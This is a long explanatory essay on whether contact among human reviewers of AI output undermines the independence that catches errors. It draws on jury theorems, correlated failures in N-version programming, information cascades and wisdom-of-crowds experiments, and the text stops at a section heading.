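# Does closer contact among human overseers of AI destroy the independence that catches errors?

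## What independence among reviewers means and how it can be lost

Gaube, Langer and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), note that either one person or a team can do this. The usual reason for using a team is that a second person may catch what the first one missed, which works only to the extent that the two don't miss the same things.

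Suppose an AI coding agent changes an online shop's software so that it retries failed payments. The change contains one hidden fault. If the connection drops after the bank has taken the money but before the confirmation arrives, the code treats the payment as failed and charges the customer twice. Three people, Ruth, Karim and Ingrid, check the change before it goes live. They are reviewers (people who check a piece of work or a decision) and, because the work comes from an AI system, also overseers. According to *Review output from Copilot*, by GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, if a project requires approvals, the person who set the site's AI agent to work cannot supply one of them, and somebody else has to approve the change.

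Should the three reviewers see each other's verdicts, discuss the change, or connect even more closely? The question matters now because AI agents can act faster and at greater scale than their human overseers can follow, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns, so each hour of human checking has to cover more. It also matters because AI companies have begun to take in outside evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for several such organisations inside each company and encourages them to share how their conclusions differ.

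### Independence given the truth

Two reviewers are independent if, once you know the truth about a case, learning that one of them erred tells you nothing about whether the other did. Suppose that each of the three flags a faulty change four times in five, and passes a sound one four times in five. (All the figures in this example are invented.) For a change that does contain a fault, independence between Ruth and Karim means that

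P(Karim misses it | fault, Ruth misses it) = P(Karim misses it | fault) = 0.2.

If Ingrid is independent of them both, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Their catch rate, which is the share of real errors that at least one reviewer flags, is then 99.2%. If the three always miss the same faults, the catch rate is 80%, the same as Ruth's alone.

The definition of independence needs the words "given the truth". Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use a courtroom example in *Independent Opinions?* to show why. If a competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the next competent juror is more likely to think so too. Their opinions are correlated because both follow the facts, and this doesn't make them any less independent. Likewise, if half of all changes are faulty, Ruth and Karim will agree on 68% of them while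 remaining perfectly independent, whereas two people tossing coins would agree on 50%.

So a high rate of agreement is not by itself a sign of trouble. To find out whether Ruth and Karim are independent, someone has to look at the cases where one of them was wrong, which requires knowing the right answers. The check also has to cover faulty and sound changes separately. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which studies panels of AI reviewers, allows the dependence between members to differ between good and bad cases. People could easily show the same pattern. For example, two reviewers might both miss dropped connections but raise false alarms about quite different things.

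### Coupling and common sources

Reviewers have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same cases. There are two routes to this.

One way reviewers lose independence is through coupling, meaning any channel by which one reviewer's judgement can affect another's. Suppose Ruth misses an error in some payment code and approves the change. Because Karim sees her approval, he skims the code instead of reading it line by line, and this helps cause him to miss the error too.

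The other is a common source, which shapes several reviewers' judgements without any contact between them. Even if the three reviewers worked in separate buildings and never spoke, they may still have taken the same in-house course, which never dealt with dropped connections. They run the same automated tests, none of which cuts the connection halfway, and they read the same summary, in which the coding agent describes the retry as safe. An AI assistant's verdict can also be a common source. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review by the site's AI reviewer now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. If that assessment is wrong and all three reviewers read it, they start from the same mistake.

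The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sorts the sources of dependence among voters into shared evidence, shared influences on how people think (a language, a method, a hypothesis) and shared circumstances unrelated to the case, such as noise or heat. For courtrooms and many expert panels, Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, attribute the connection between jurors' votes mainly to the one body of evidence they have all seen, which means that more jurors will not help if every witness lies.

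Reviewers who took the same course can lose their independence without ever communicating. Suppose that half of all faults are easy and everyone finds them. The other half involve something the course left out, and each reviewer misses 40% of those. Each still misses 20% of all faults, as before. But if Ruth has missed a fault, it must be one of the hard ones, so Karim's chance of missing it is 40% rather than 20%. The chance that all three miss a fault rises from 0.8% to 3.2%. Among the hard faults alone, the three are still independent, since no reviewer has influenced another. The correlation arises because some faults are harder than others, and the same ones are hard for all three.

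Keeping reviewers apart therefore removes coupling but leaves every common source in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "tempting mistake" to believe that votes are statistically independent once they do not affect one another, and the word "independent" itself encourages the mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) discusses a method of making software reliable by having several versions of a program vote on the answer. The method assumes that programs "developed independently will fail independently". The first "independently" means that the developers worked separately, while the second means that one program's failure does not change the probability that another will fail. Evidence is needed to show that programs developed separately meet the second condition.

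The EU's AI Act has a rule that addresses only contact between reviewers. It covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, with exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. *Article 14* takes effect for these systems on 2 December 2027. The Act's recital on the subject, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Two colleagues with the same training, comparing the same blurred image with the system's match, could satisfy the rule and still make the same mistake.

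### Four degrees of contact

When reviewers have no contact, each records a verdict without knowing the others', so their errors can coincide only through common sources or by chance. But Karim still knows that two other people will look at the change, and may check it less carefully as a result. Gaube and colleagues worked through the oversight of an AI hiring system with two designated overseers and identified a risk that, because they shared responsibility, neither would fully take it on. That would lower each reviewer's accuracy even if their misses coincided no more than before.

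At the next degree of contact, reviewers see one another's verdicts. Karim learns that Ruth approved, but not which files she opened or what she tested. He cannot check her reasoning, so he can only decide how much her approval should count.

When reviewers discuss their reasons, they share evidence as well as verdicts. Ingrid, who once worked at a bank, asks what happens if the confirmation never arrives. Karim can now run that case himself and see the double charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this effect with a causal diagram. Each time a group member shares a source, the diagram gains an arrow from that source to another member's vote. The members' judgements then rest on more evidence, but they also have more of that evidence in common. Reasons can also mislead, as when Ruth sincerely and persuasively argues that the bank rejects duplicate charges, when it does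 not.

The closest form of contact is a direct brain link, as in proposals to link overseers' brains. A brain-to-brain interface reads a signal from one person's brain and delivers it to another's by stimulation. If the signal carried only a verdict, it would differ from an approval on a screen mainly in how it arrived. It might also carry something less fully formed, such as a sense that something is wrong, and it is an open question whether Karim could tell that from a suspicion of his own. Equipment that only reads several people's brains and combines the readings sends nothing to anyone, so its users have no contact with one another in the sense meant here.

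The timing of contact matters as well as its degree. If all three reviewers file their verdicts before they talk, the conversation cannot remove a flag that Ingrid has already recorded. If they talk first and then vote in secret, their votes do not influence one another, but the conversation has already influenced every vote.

### Noticing an error and deciding what to do

A review group has two jobs, and contact among reviewers may affect them differently. The first is to notice the fault, which takes only one member to flag it. The catch rate measures how often the group does this. The second is to reach a group verdict, a single answer formed from the members' answers by average, majority or arbitration. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish monitoring, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong, from deciding whether and how to intervene.

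A group can catch a fault and still approve the change that contains it. Suppose Ingrid flags the double charge, Ruth and Karim see nothing wrong, and the team decides by majority. The group has caught the fault because one of its members flagged it, but it approves the change by two votes to one.

If the team blocks any change that draws a flag, three independent reviewers who are each right four times in five will let through only 0.8% of faulty changes, but they will also block 48.8% of sound ones, because a single false alarm is enough. A majority rule lets through 10.4% of faulty changes and blocks 10.4% of sound ones. As *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* sets out for AI panels, the best number of votes to require depends on how often members err in each kind of case and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Many false alarms are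 worth accepting to prevent a double charge to thousands of customers, but not to prevent a misspelt button label. In practice, a flag usually leads to a second look, and the people doing it have to judge how much weight to give the flag.

### The case for contact and the case against it

One argument for contact is that reviewers can share what they know. Ingrid knows something about banks that the other two do not, and if the three never talk, her knowledge protects the shop only when she happens to apply it to the right line of code. Talking also helps the weakest reviewer most, because a person who has misread the code can hear why. It also gives a correct flag raised by only one reviewer some chance of surviving the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether deliberation is an "independence underminer or competence booster" and cautiously favours the second view. It conjectures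 that discussion usually improves judgement because it broadens the basis on which each person judges.

Those who favour separation answer that contact spreads confident mistakes as well as knowledge, along with the impression that somebody has already checked. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that if most people follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader. The loss of independence is also hard to see from outside. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that an AI panel whose members are all wrong looks as certain as a panel can look, and that the error can't be detected from the verdicts. Similarly, three approvals on the shop's change might mean that three reviewers read it carefully, or that one read it and the other two went along.

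The two sides can both be right about the same discussion. Suppose three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and discussion raises that to 95% but makes them always give the same answer. The accuracy of their majority verdict rises from 89.6% to 95%. If one flag is enough to block a change, the share of sound changes blocked falls from 48.8% to 5%. But the share of faults caught also falls, from 99.2% to 95%, so more than six times as many faults get past all three reviewers. Once their errors are identical, discussion improves the majority verdict if it raises individual accuracy above 89.6%, but it improves the catch rate only if it raises that accuracy above 99.2%.

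## What the mathematics says about extra reviewers and about copying

The 89.6% that three independent reviewers reach by majority vote is an example of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that members of a group choose between two answers, that each has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members err independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, which avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

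The 89.6% combines the 51.2% of cases in which all three reviewers are right with the 38.4% in which exactly two are. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right in 94.2% of cases and a majority of eleven in 98.8%. If each is right only 60% of the time, a majority of three is right in 64.8% of cases, but a majority of 101 is right in about 98%, because the share of correct votes in a large independent group is usually close to 60% and so rarely falls below half.

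By the same arithmetic, adding reviewers makes a majority vote less accurate when each reviewer is right less than half the time. If each reviewer spots a certain kind of fault in only 40% of cases, a majority of three will spot it 35.2% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 24.7%. The catch rate still improves: with eleven reviewers, at least one flags the fault 99.6% of the time. Reviewers who are 80% accurate overall can easily have a few kinds of fault that they miss more often than not.

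The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Condorcet's two main assumptions are in tension. To make the votes independent, you have to hold fixed everything the voters share, such as their evidence and training. But then, in some cases, the shared material will mislead the voters, who will be right less than half the time. In a revised theorem that allows for such cases, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the shared material points to the right answer. If the coding agent's summary misleads most readers about one change in ten, adding readers will not raise the majority's accuracy above about 90%.

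### How many independent reviewers a group is worth

Suppose the reviewers estimate how many customers a fault would overcharge, and the team takes the average. Each estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The error of the average of n estimates then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

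m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6 independent ones. Ten more raise the figure only to 4.2. As more are added, the figure approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so it never exceeds five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made this kind of comparison between dependent and independent sources. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, which retraces their analysis, suggests that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, but also notes that agreement between judges varies widely by field. A correlation measured in medicine, for example, may not apply to people who check code.

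### What shared blind spots do to the catch rate

The effective number applies to averages, and it can badly mislead a team that cares about its catch rate. Suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to everyone and that reviewers miss the rest independently. For each reviewer still to miss 20% overall, they must miss 15.8% of the visible ones. The chance that all three miss a fault is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%,

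compared with 0.8% if they were fully independent. The table sets this beside the earlier example of the shared training course, which is its second row. In every row, each reviewer misses 20% of faults.

| How hard the faults are | Correlation between two reviewers' misses | Majority of three misses the fault | All three miss it | All ten miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0 | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
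| Half easy, half missed 40% of the time | 0.25 | 17.6% | 3.2% | 0.005% |
| 5% invisible, the rest equally hard | 0.21 | 11.4% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

The reviewers who took the same course have a higher correlation and a worse majority verdict than those with a small but complete blind spot. Yet ten of them would catch practically everything, while ten reviewers with the blind spot would catch barely more than three such reviewers would. So the average correlation alone isn't enough to predict how many faults an extra reviewer will catch. The team also needs to know what share of faults nobody would see, which its own review records can't show. It discovers those faults when they do damage, or when someone plants known faults to test the team.

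### Averages and the diversity prediction theorem

For numerical estimates, an exact identity links the error of a group's average to the errors of its members. It goes by the name of the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. Suppose a fault would overcharge 100 customers, and Ruth, Karim and Ingrid estimate 80, 110 and 140. The average of their estimates is 110, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Subtracting their diversity, 600, from 700 gives the group's squared error of 100.

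Increasing diversity does not always make the group's average more accurate, because the same change can also raise the average squared error. The identity is therefore not a reason to seek diversity for its own sake. If Ingrid changes her estimate from 140 to 200, diversity rises from 600 to 2,600, but the average squared error rises from 700 to 3,500, so the squared error of the group's average rises from 100 to 900. Diversity helps when people err in opposite directions without being further from the truth.

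By the same identity, contact can make individuals more accurate without making the group more accurate. If all three talk and settle on 110, their average squared error falls from 700 to 100, while the group's squared error stays at 100. Experiments are needed to find out whether real conversations pull people towards the average or towards a more or less accurate estimate.

### Why people who never communicate fail on the same cases

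People who have no contact still err together when the same faults are hard for all of them, as the training-course example showed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into a formula for N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. For reviewers, x is a fault and θ(x) is the proportion of available reviewers who would miss it.

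Now pick two reviewers at random and keep them apart. On a fault with difficulty θ, the chance that both miss it is θ². Averaged over all faults, this gives

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two reviewers' misses were independent, the chance that both miss a fault would be the first term alone. So reviewers who never communicate will be independent across all faults only if every fault is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. The dependence comes from variation in difficulty, and a low average failure rate does not prevent it. In the training-course example, θ is 0 for half the faults and 0.4 for the rest. The square of its mean is 0.04 and its variance is also 0.04, so two reviewers miss the same fault twice as often as independent ones would.

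Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single version of a program fails, on average, twice in 10,000 runs. On about 99% of inputs no programmer's version fails, and on the hardest inputs only 10% of versions do. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion runs. With difficulty varying as described, it takes seventeen versions to reach that rate. They chose these figures as plausible, since nobody had yet measured the real ones. They also gave an example in which 60% of versions fail on a small set of inputs and none fail elsewhere. In that case, adding versions makes the majority vote less reliable, however rare those inputs are.

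The formula assumes that both reviewers come from the same pool. If the second comes from a pool of people who find different faults hard to spot, the covariance between the two pools' difficulties replaces the variance. The covariance can be close to zero, and if it is negative, the pair does better than independent reviewers. Keeping Ruth and Karim in separate rooms doesn't change the covariance, but replacing Karim with someone who trained elsewhere might.

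### Twenty-seven programs and a long dispute

Knight and Leveson tested independence with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a separate reference program.

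Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

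The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four of the student programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed the errors to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain them. When they asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

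The result angered supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual process that used classroom programmers, a small task and too little testing. They pointed out that UCLA's own project had only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that the team removed before acceptance.

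In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because faults that looked unrelated had often made their own programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether failures were independent, and they argued that the team's 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the programs were practically the same. They also cited a NASA project that had tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and had rejected it too.

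The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, because the critics produced no set of programs that had passed a statistical test for it. The objection about students has more force as a warning against generalising, though the UCLA team had also used students. Cai, Lyu (one of the original critics) and Vouk still described fault correlation as a debatable topic in a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

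Voting still helped despite the correlated failures. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) returned to the 27 programs and found that a vote among three failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. The benefit is also hard to predict. In the NASA data, the paper found improvements of 2 to 64 times, depending on the test conditions.

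Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models, using coding tools from five companies or projects, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases, and 27 of those made no errors in the million cases that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the tool or the language did not remove the overlap. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

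Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible trios. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst trio on 419. A vote among three can overrule one very bad program, but not a mistake that two of the three have made.

All these results concern people and machines that write programs, whereas reviewers look for faults in something already written. Still, there is some reason to expect reviewers to have the same trouble. In their reply, Knight and Leveson describe a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who devise tests tend to make the same errors as people who write programs. If that holds for Ruth, Karim and Ingrid, the faults all three miss will often be ones that also seemed right to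 whoever wrote the code.

### How copying starts

Coupling can make a group's errors coincide even when its members start with independent evidence and reason perfectly. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of how this happens. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory.

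Suppose that half of all changes are faulty, and that each reviewer's own reading of the code is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The reviewers decide in turn. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and wants their own verdict to be right. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own reading.

Ruth decides first, so she follows her reading. If Karim's reading agrees with her verdict, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two readings cancel out and he goes with his own. Anyone who sees both verdicts can therefore work out what each of them saw.

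Suppose Ingrid reviews the change third, after Ruth and Karim have both approved it, and her own reading points to a fault. She now has two readings in favour and one against. Hers cancels one of the other two, and the remaining one makes it 70% likely that the change is sound, so she approves it. She would also have approved it if her own reading had been favourable, so the fourth reviewer can't learn from her approval what she saw. The fourth reviewer therefore faces the same choice she did, and so does every later reviewer. This is an information cascade, in which people reasonably copy earlier choices and so add no information of their own.

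If Ruth and Karim disagree, their readings cancel out and Ingrid starts afresh, as if she were first. So each pair of reviewers has three possible outcomes. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which starts a correct cascade. Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which starts a wrong one. In the other 42% of cases they disagree and the next pair begins again. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is therefore

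0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%.

It usually comes quickly. A cascade has formed after two reviewers in 58% of cases and after ten in almost 99%.

The chance of error stays at 15.5% however many people decide in turn. That is only slightly better than a majority of five independent reviewers with the same 70% accuracy, which is wrong 16.3% of the time. A majority of eleven independent reviewers is wrong about 7.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

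Each person who copies is still right more often as a result. Ingrid would be right 70% of the time alone, but she is right 78.4% of the time when she takes account of Ruth and Karim, and people far down the queue reach 84.5%. None of them has any reason of their own to stop copying, although the group learns nothing more once the cascade begins.

The damage to the catch rate is worse. The first two reviewers both approve a faulty change 9% of the time, and everyone after them then approves it too. Eleven independent reviewers would all miss the fault about twice in a million cases. The comparison depends on each reviewer caring only about being right. A reviewer who knew that a single flag would trigger a second look might raise one on weaker evidence.

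The rule for ties also matters. If Karim tossed a coin whenever his reading conflicted with Ruth's verdict, Ingrid could no longer be sure what he had seen, and the chance of a wrong cascade would be 24.7%, according to the formula Bikhchandani and colleagues give for this case. A second reviewer who always trusts his own reading therefore helps everyone after him.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade can occur only when verdicts are too coarse to show what each reviewer saw. Suppose each reviewer reports a probability instead of approving or flagging. After two favourable reports based on one reading each, Ingrid would report a 93% chance that the change is sound if her own reading is favourable, and 70% if it is not. The next reviewer can tell from her number which reading she had, so her evidence is not lost.

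Adding one more option may not help, however. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, people can choose 0, 1 or one half, and are penalised by the square of their distance from the truth. If each person's reading is right 70% of the time, the first person does best to choose one half whatever their reading. The next person learns nothing from that choice and does the same. An "unsure" button could likewise stop reviewers learning from each other's choices if it became the safe choice for everyone.

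Cascades are also easier to break when private evidence varies in strength, because occasionally someone sees evidence strong enough to outweigh all the earlier verdicts. Mann (2023), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, modelled this with 25 people who would each be right two thirds of the time alone. Cascades were neither inevitable nor irreversible. Even so, varied evidence did not by itself restore the accuracy the group lost through copying. People who could see earlier choices were individually right more often than people who chose independently, but their majority was right less often.

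Sharing reasons is a more complete remedy. If Ingrid can see the evidence Ruth and Karim saw, as well as what they decided, each new reviewer adds to the evidence, and in the model a long enough sequence of reviewers almost certainly settles on the right answer. This requires independent evidence. If Ruth and Karim both relied on the coding agent's summary, Ingrid should count it once, and she can do so only if they say where their reasons came from.

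A reviewer who decides without looking at the earlier verdicts can also break a cascade. Fifty approvals in a row may rest on only two people's readings. If the fifty-first reviewer judges the change blind and flags it, the next reviewer has two readings for approval and one against. If their own reading also points to a fault, the evidence is evenly split and they will flag the change too. This works only if the others know that the blind reviewer did not look. Otherwise they may mistake a blind approval for another copy, or fail to see why a lone flag deserves more weight than the fiftieth approval.

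The order in which people speak matters too, and ordinary committee practice tends to get it wrong. If Ruth is very slightly more accurate than the others and goes first, Karim should follow her even when his own reading disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The whole queue is then right little more than 70% of the time, compared with 84.5% when all were equally accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. They show that a public announcement has the same effect as Ruth's opinion if it is slightly more accurate than each person's own reading. An AI reviewer that posts its verdict before any person has looked could also have this effect, if it is slightly more accurate than each of them and they all know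 it.

Mann proposes paying more for a correct answer when few earlier people have chosen it. For reviewers who are right 70% of the time alone, each one-vote lead for approval multiplies the relative reward for a correct flag by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. After two approvals, a correct flag must therefore pay about 5.4 times as much as a correct approval. This exactly offsets the advantage of copying, so each person does best to follow their own reading, and the majority regains the accuracy predicted by Condorcet's theorem. The organiser has to learn the right answer before paying anyone, which is easy when a test case has a known solution but much harder when the only evidence of a fault is an eventual customer complaint.

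## Experiments in which people see each other's estimates

When people see each other's estimates, they may settle on the average or drift towards an answer that is better or worse than the average. Researchers usually test this with general-knowledge questions or pictures of jars of sweets, because they know the right answers and can score every guess.

### The Zurich experiment

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students at ETH Zürich, run in 12 sessions of 12. The students answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders registered there in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles, could not talk, and gave five estimates in a row for each question.

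For two questions, students learned nothing about the others' estimates between rounds. For another two, they saw the average of all 12 estimates from the previous round. For the remaining two, they saw a chart of everyone's estimates from every earlier round. The questions rotated between these conditions from session to session, so each condition produced 24 sets of group answers.

Each estimate earned 1.40 Swiss francs if it was within 10% of the truth, 0.70 if within 20%, and 0.35 if within 40%. Nobody gained by agreeing with the others or by beating them, so people's only reason to look at someone else's estimate was that it might improve their own. There was also no leader and no argument, which makes this a very mild form of contact.

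The first estimates were badly skewed. The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary average of the first estimates was 838 because a few students guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so reduces the effect of extreme guesses. The geometric mean for the murders was 174. The group's average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in 77.1% of cases on the logarithmic scale, but in only 21.3% on the ordinary scale.

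They reported three effects of seeing other people's estimates. In one, which they called the social influence effect, the estimates moved much closer together but the group's error did not fall significantly.

The range reduction effect concerns where the truth falls among a group's 12 estimates when they are sorted from lowest to highest. A group scores six if the truth lies between the two middle estimates and zero if it lies outside the range of all 12. Groups whose members saw each other's estimates scored about one point lower than groups whose members did not. An outsider who used the spread of estimates to judge the plausible range would therefore have been more likely to miss the truth.

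The confidence effect was a rise in students' certainty about their answers. Students rated their certainty from one to six after their first and last estimates, and it rose more when they had seen others' estimates, although the group's answer was no better.

Despite the paper's title, the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues put this down to a quirk of the design. The screen showed the ordinary average, which was usually far too high, while the geometric mean of the students' estimates was a little too low, so seeing the average pulled their estimates up towards the truth. If the students had tended to guess too high, the same display would have pulled them away from it. Contact did, however, make the range of estimates less useful and the students' sense of how much they knew less reliable.

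### The 2014 reply

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found the Zurich result surprising and ran a similar experiment with undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. The experiment had 16 questions and three conditions, each with 92 to 96 students. In one condition, students answered every question twice on their own. In the other two, they answered alone, chatted online for 90 seconds with a group of eight to ten, and then answered again in private. The chat page showed everyone's first estimate and confidence. Some chat groups earned money for individual accuracy and others for the accuracy of the group's median, but the payment rule made no consistent difference.

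Students who chatted improved on 12 of the 16 questions under either payment scheme, while those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. One large gain was on the circumference of the Earth, which is 24,901 miles at the equator. Among students paid individually, the median error fell from 20,500 miles to 7,099. Talking did not help on some other questions. The same students' median error in estimating the share of Americans who have a pet went from 23 percentage points to 25.

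The better-informed students also changed their estimates less. On 12 of the 16 questions, the person with the best first estimate in each group changed it less than the others did, and on all 16 the person with the worst changed it more. But the groups' second answers were still less accurate than their best members' first answers. That is a hard standard to meet, because the best of ten guesses is partly luck and nobody knew at the time whose it was.

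Gürçay and colleagues then reanalysed the Zurich data. When they measured error as the plain distance from the truth, contact had helped the Zurich students too. When they applied the logarithmic measure to their own data, they reached much the same conclusions as Lorenz and colleagues. The two sets of data therefore agree, and the dispute is largely about how to measure error. It is also about whether to measure it for individuals or for the group's average. The main tests in the 2014 reply compare the errors of individual students, whereas the Zurich paper is about the average, which can stay the same while individuals improve.

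The reply is less persuasive on confidence. It found no systematic rise, but it measured confidence by how many of the others each member of a chat group expected to do better than. A whole group can become surer of its answer without any member expecting to do better than more of the others.

The Zurich students exchanged only numbers and the Pennsylvania students also exchanged reasons, but comparing the two experiments cannot show what the reasons added. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tests this directly, though with AI models as the participants. The models estimated the number of plastic discs in a jar from 14 photographs. They became more accurate after seeing each other's numbers, and more accurate still after a discussion. What people discuss may also matter. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* compared human groups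 told to share their estimates with groups told to break the question into smaller ones and calculate an answer. As its title indicates, the second approach worked better.

### Who sees whose answer

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the effect of contact depends on who is connected to whom. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them into groups of 40. Thirteen groups were decentralised networks, in which everyone has equal influence, and each person saw the average answer of four others. Another thirteen were centralised networks, in which a few people influence many. In each of these, 39 people saw only the answer of the remaining member, who was chosen at random. Members of the eight control groups had no contact with each other.

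Everyone answered each question three times, once alone and twice after seeing their neighbours' average. The answers were either counts or totals, such as the calories in a meal or the sweets in a jar, or percentages, such as the share of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Nobody knew the shape of their network, and the screens looked the same in both kinds of network.

The table gives the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of the first estimates for the question.

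| Type of group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person's answer pulls the average towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person's answer pulls it away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Twelve of the 13 decentralised groups improved. Their members' individual errors fell by 23%, and the spread of their estimates by 43%. The centralised groups showed no reliable change overall, because they were about as likely to get worse as to get better, depending on the person at the centre.

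The decentralised groups improved, even though equal influence should have left their average estimates where they were. To explain this, Becker and colleagues used a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, in which each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' old ones. If people who are closer to the truth give their own estimates more weight, they pull the group towards it. In the experiment, people with larger errors did make larger revisions, even after allowing for how far they had started from their neighbours (a correlation of 0.25), and the groups in which this tendency was strongest improved most.

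*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, concludes that organisations may gain more from managing who talks to whom than from keeping people apart. It also uses simulations to argue that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

The gain was modest, however, and the central people had no special expertise. Accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04), so no organiser could have picked a good person for the middle. The experiment did not test how well a team would do if its lead reviewer really did know more about payments than anyone else.

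### When one influential person helps

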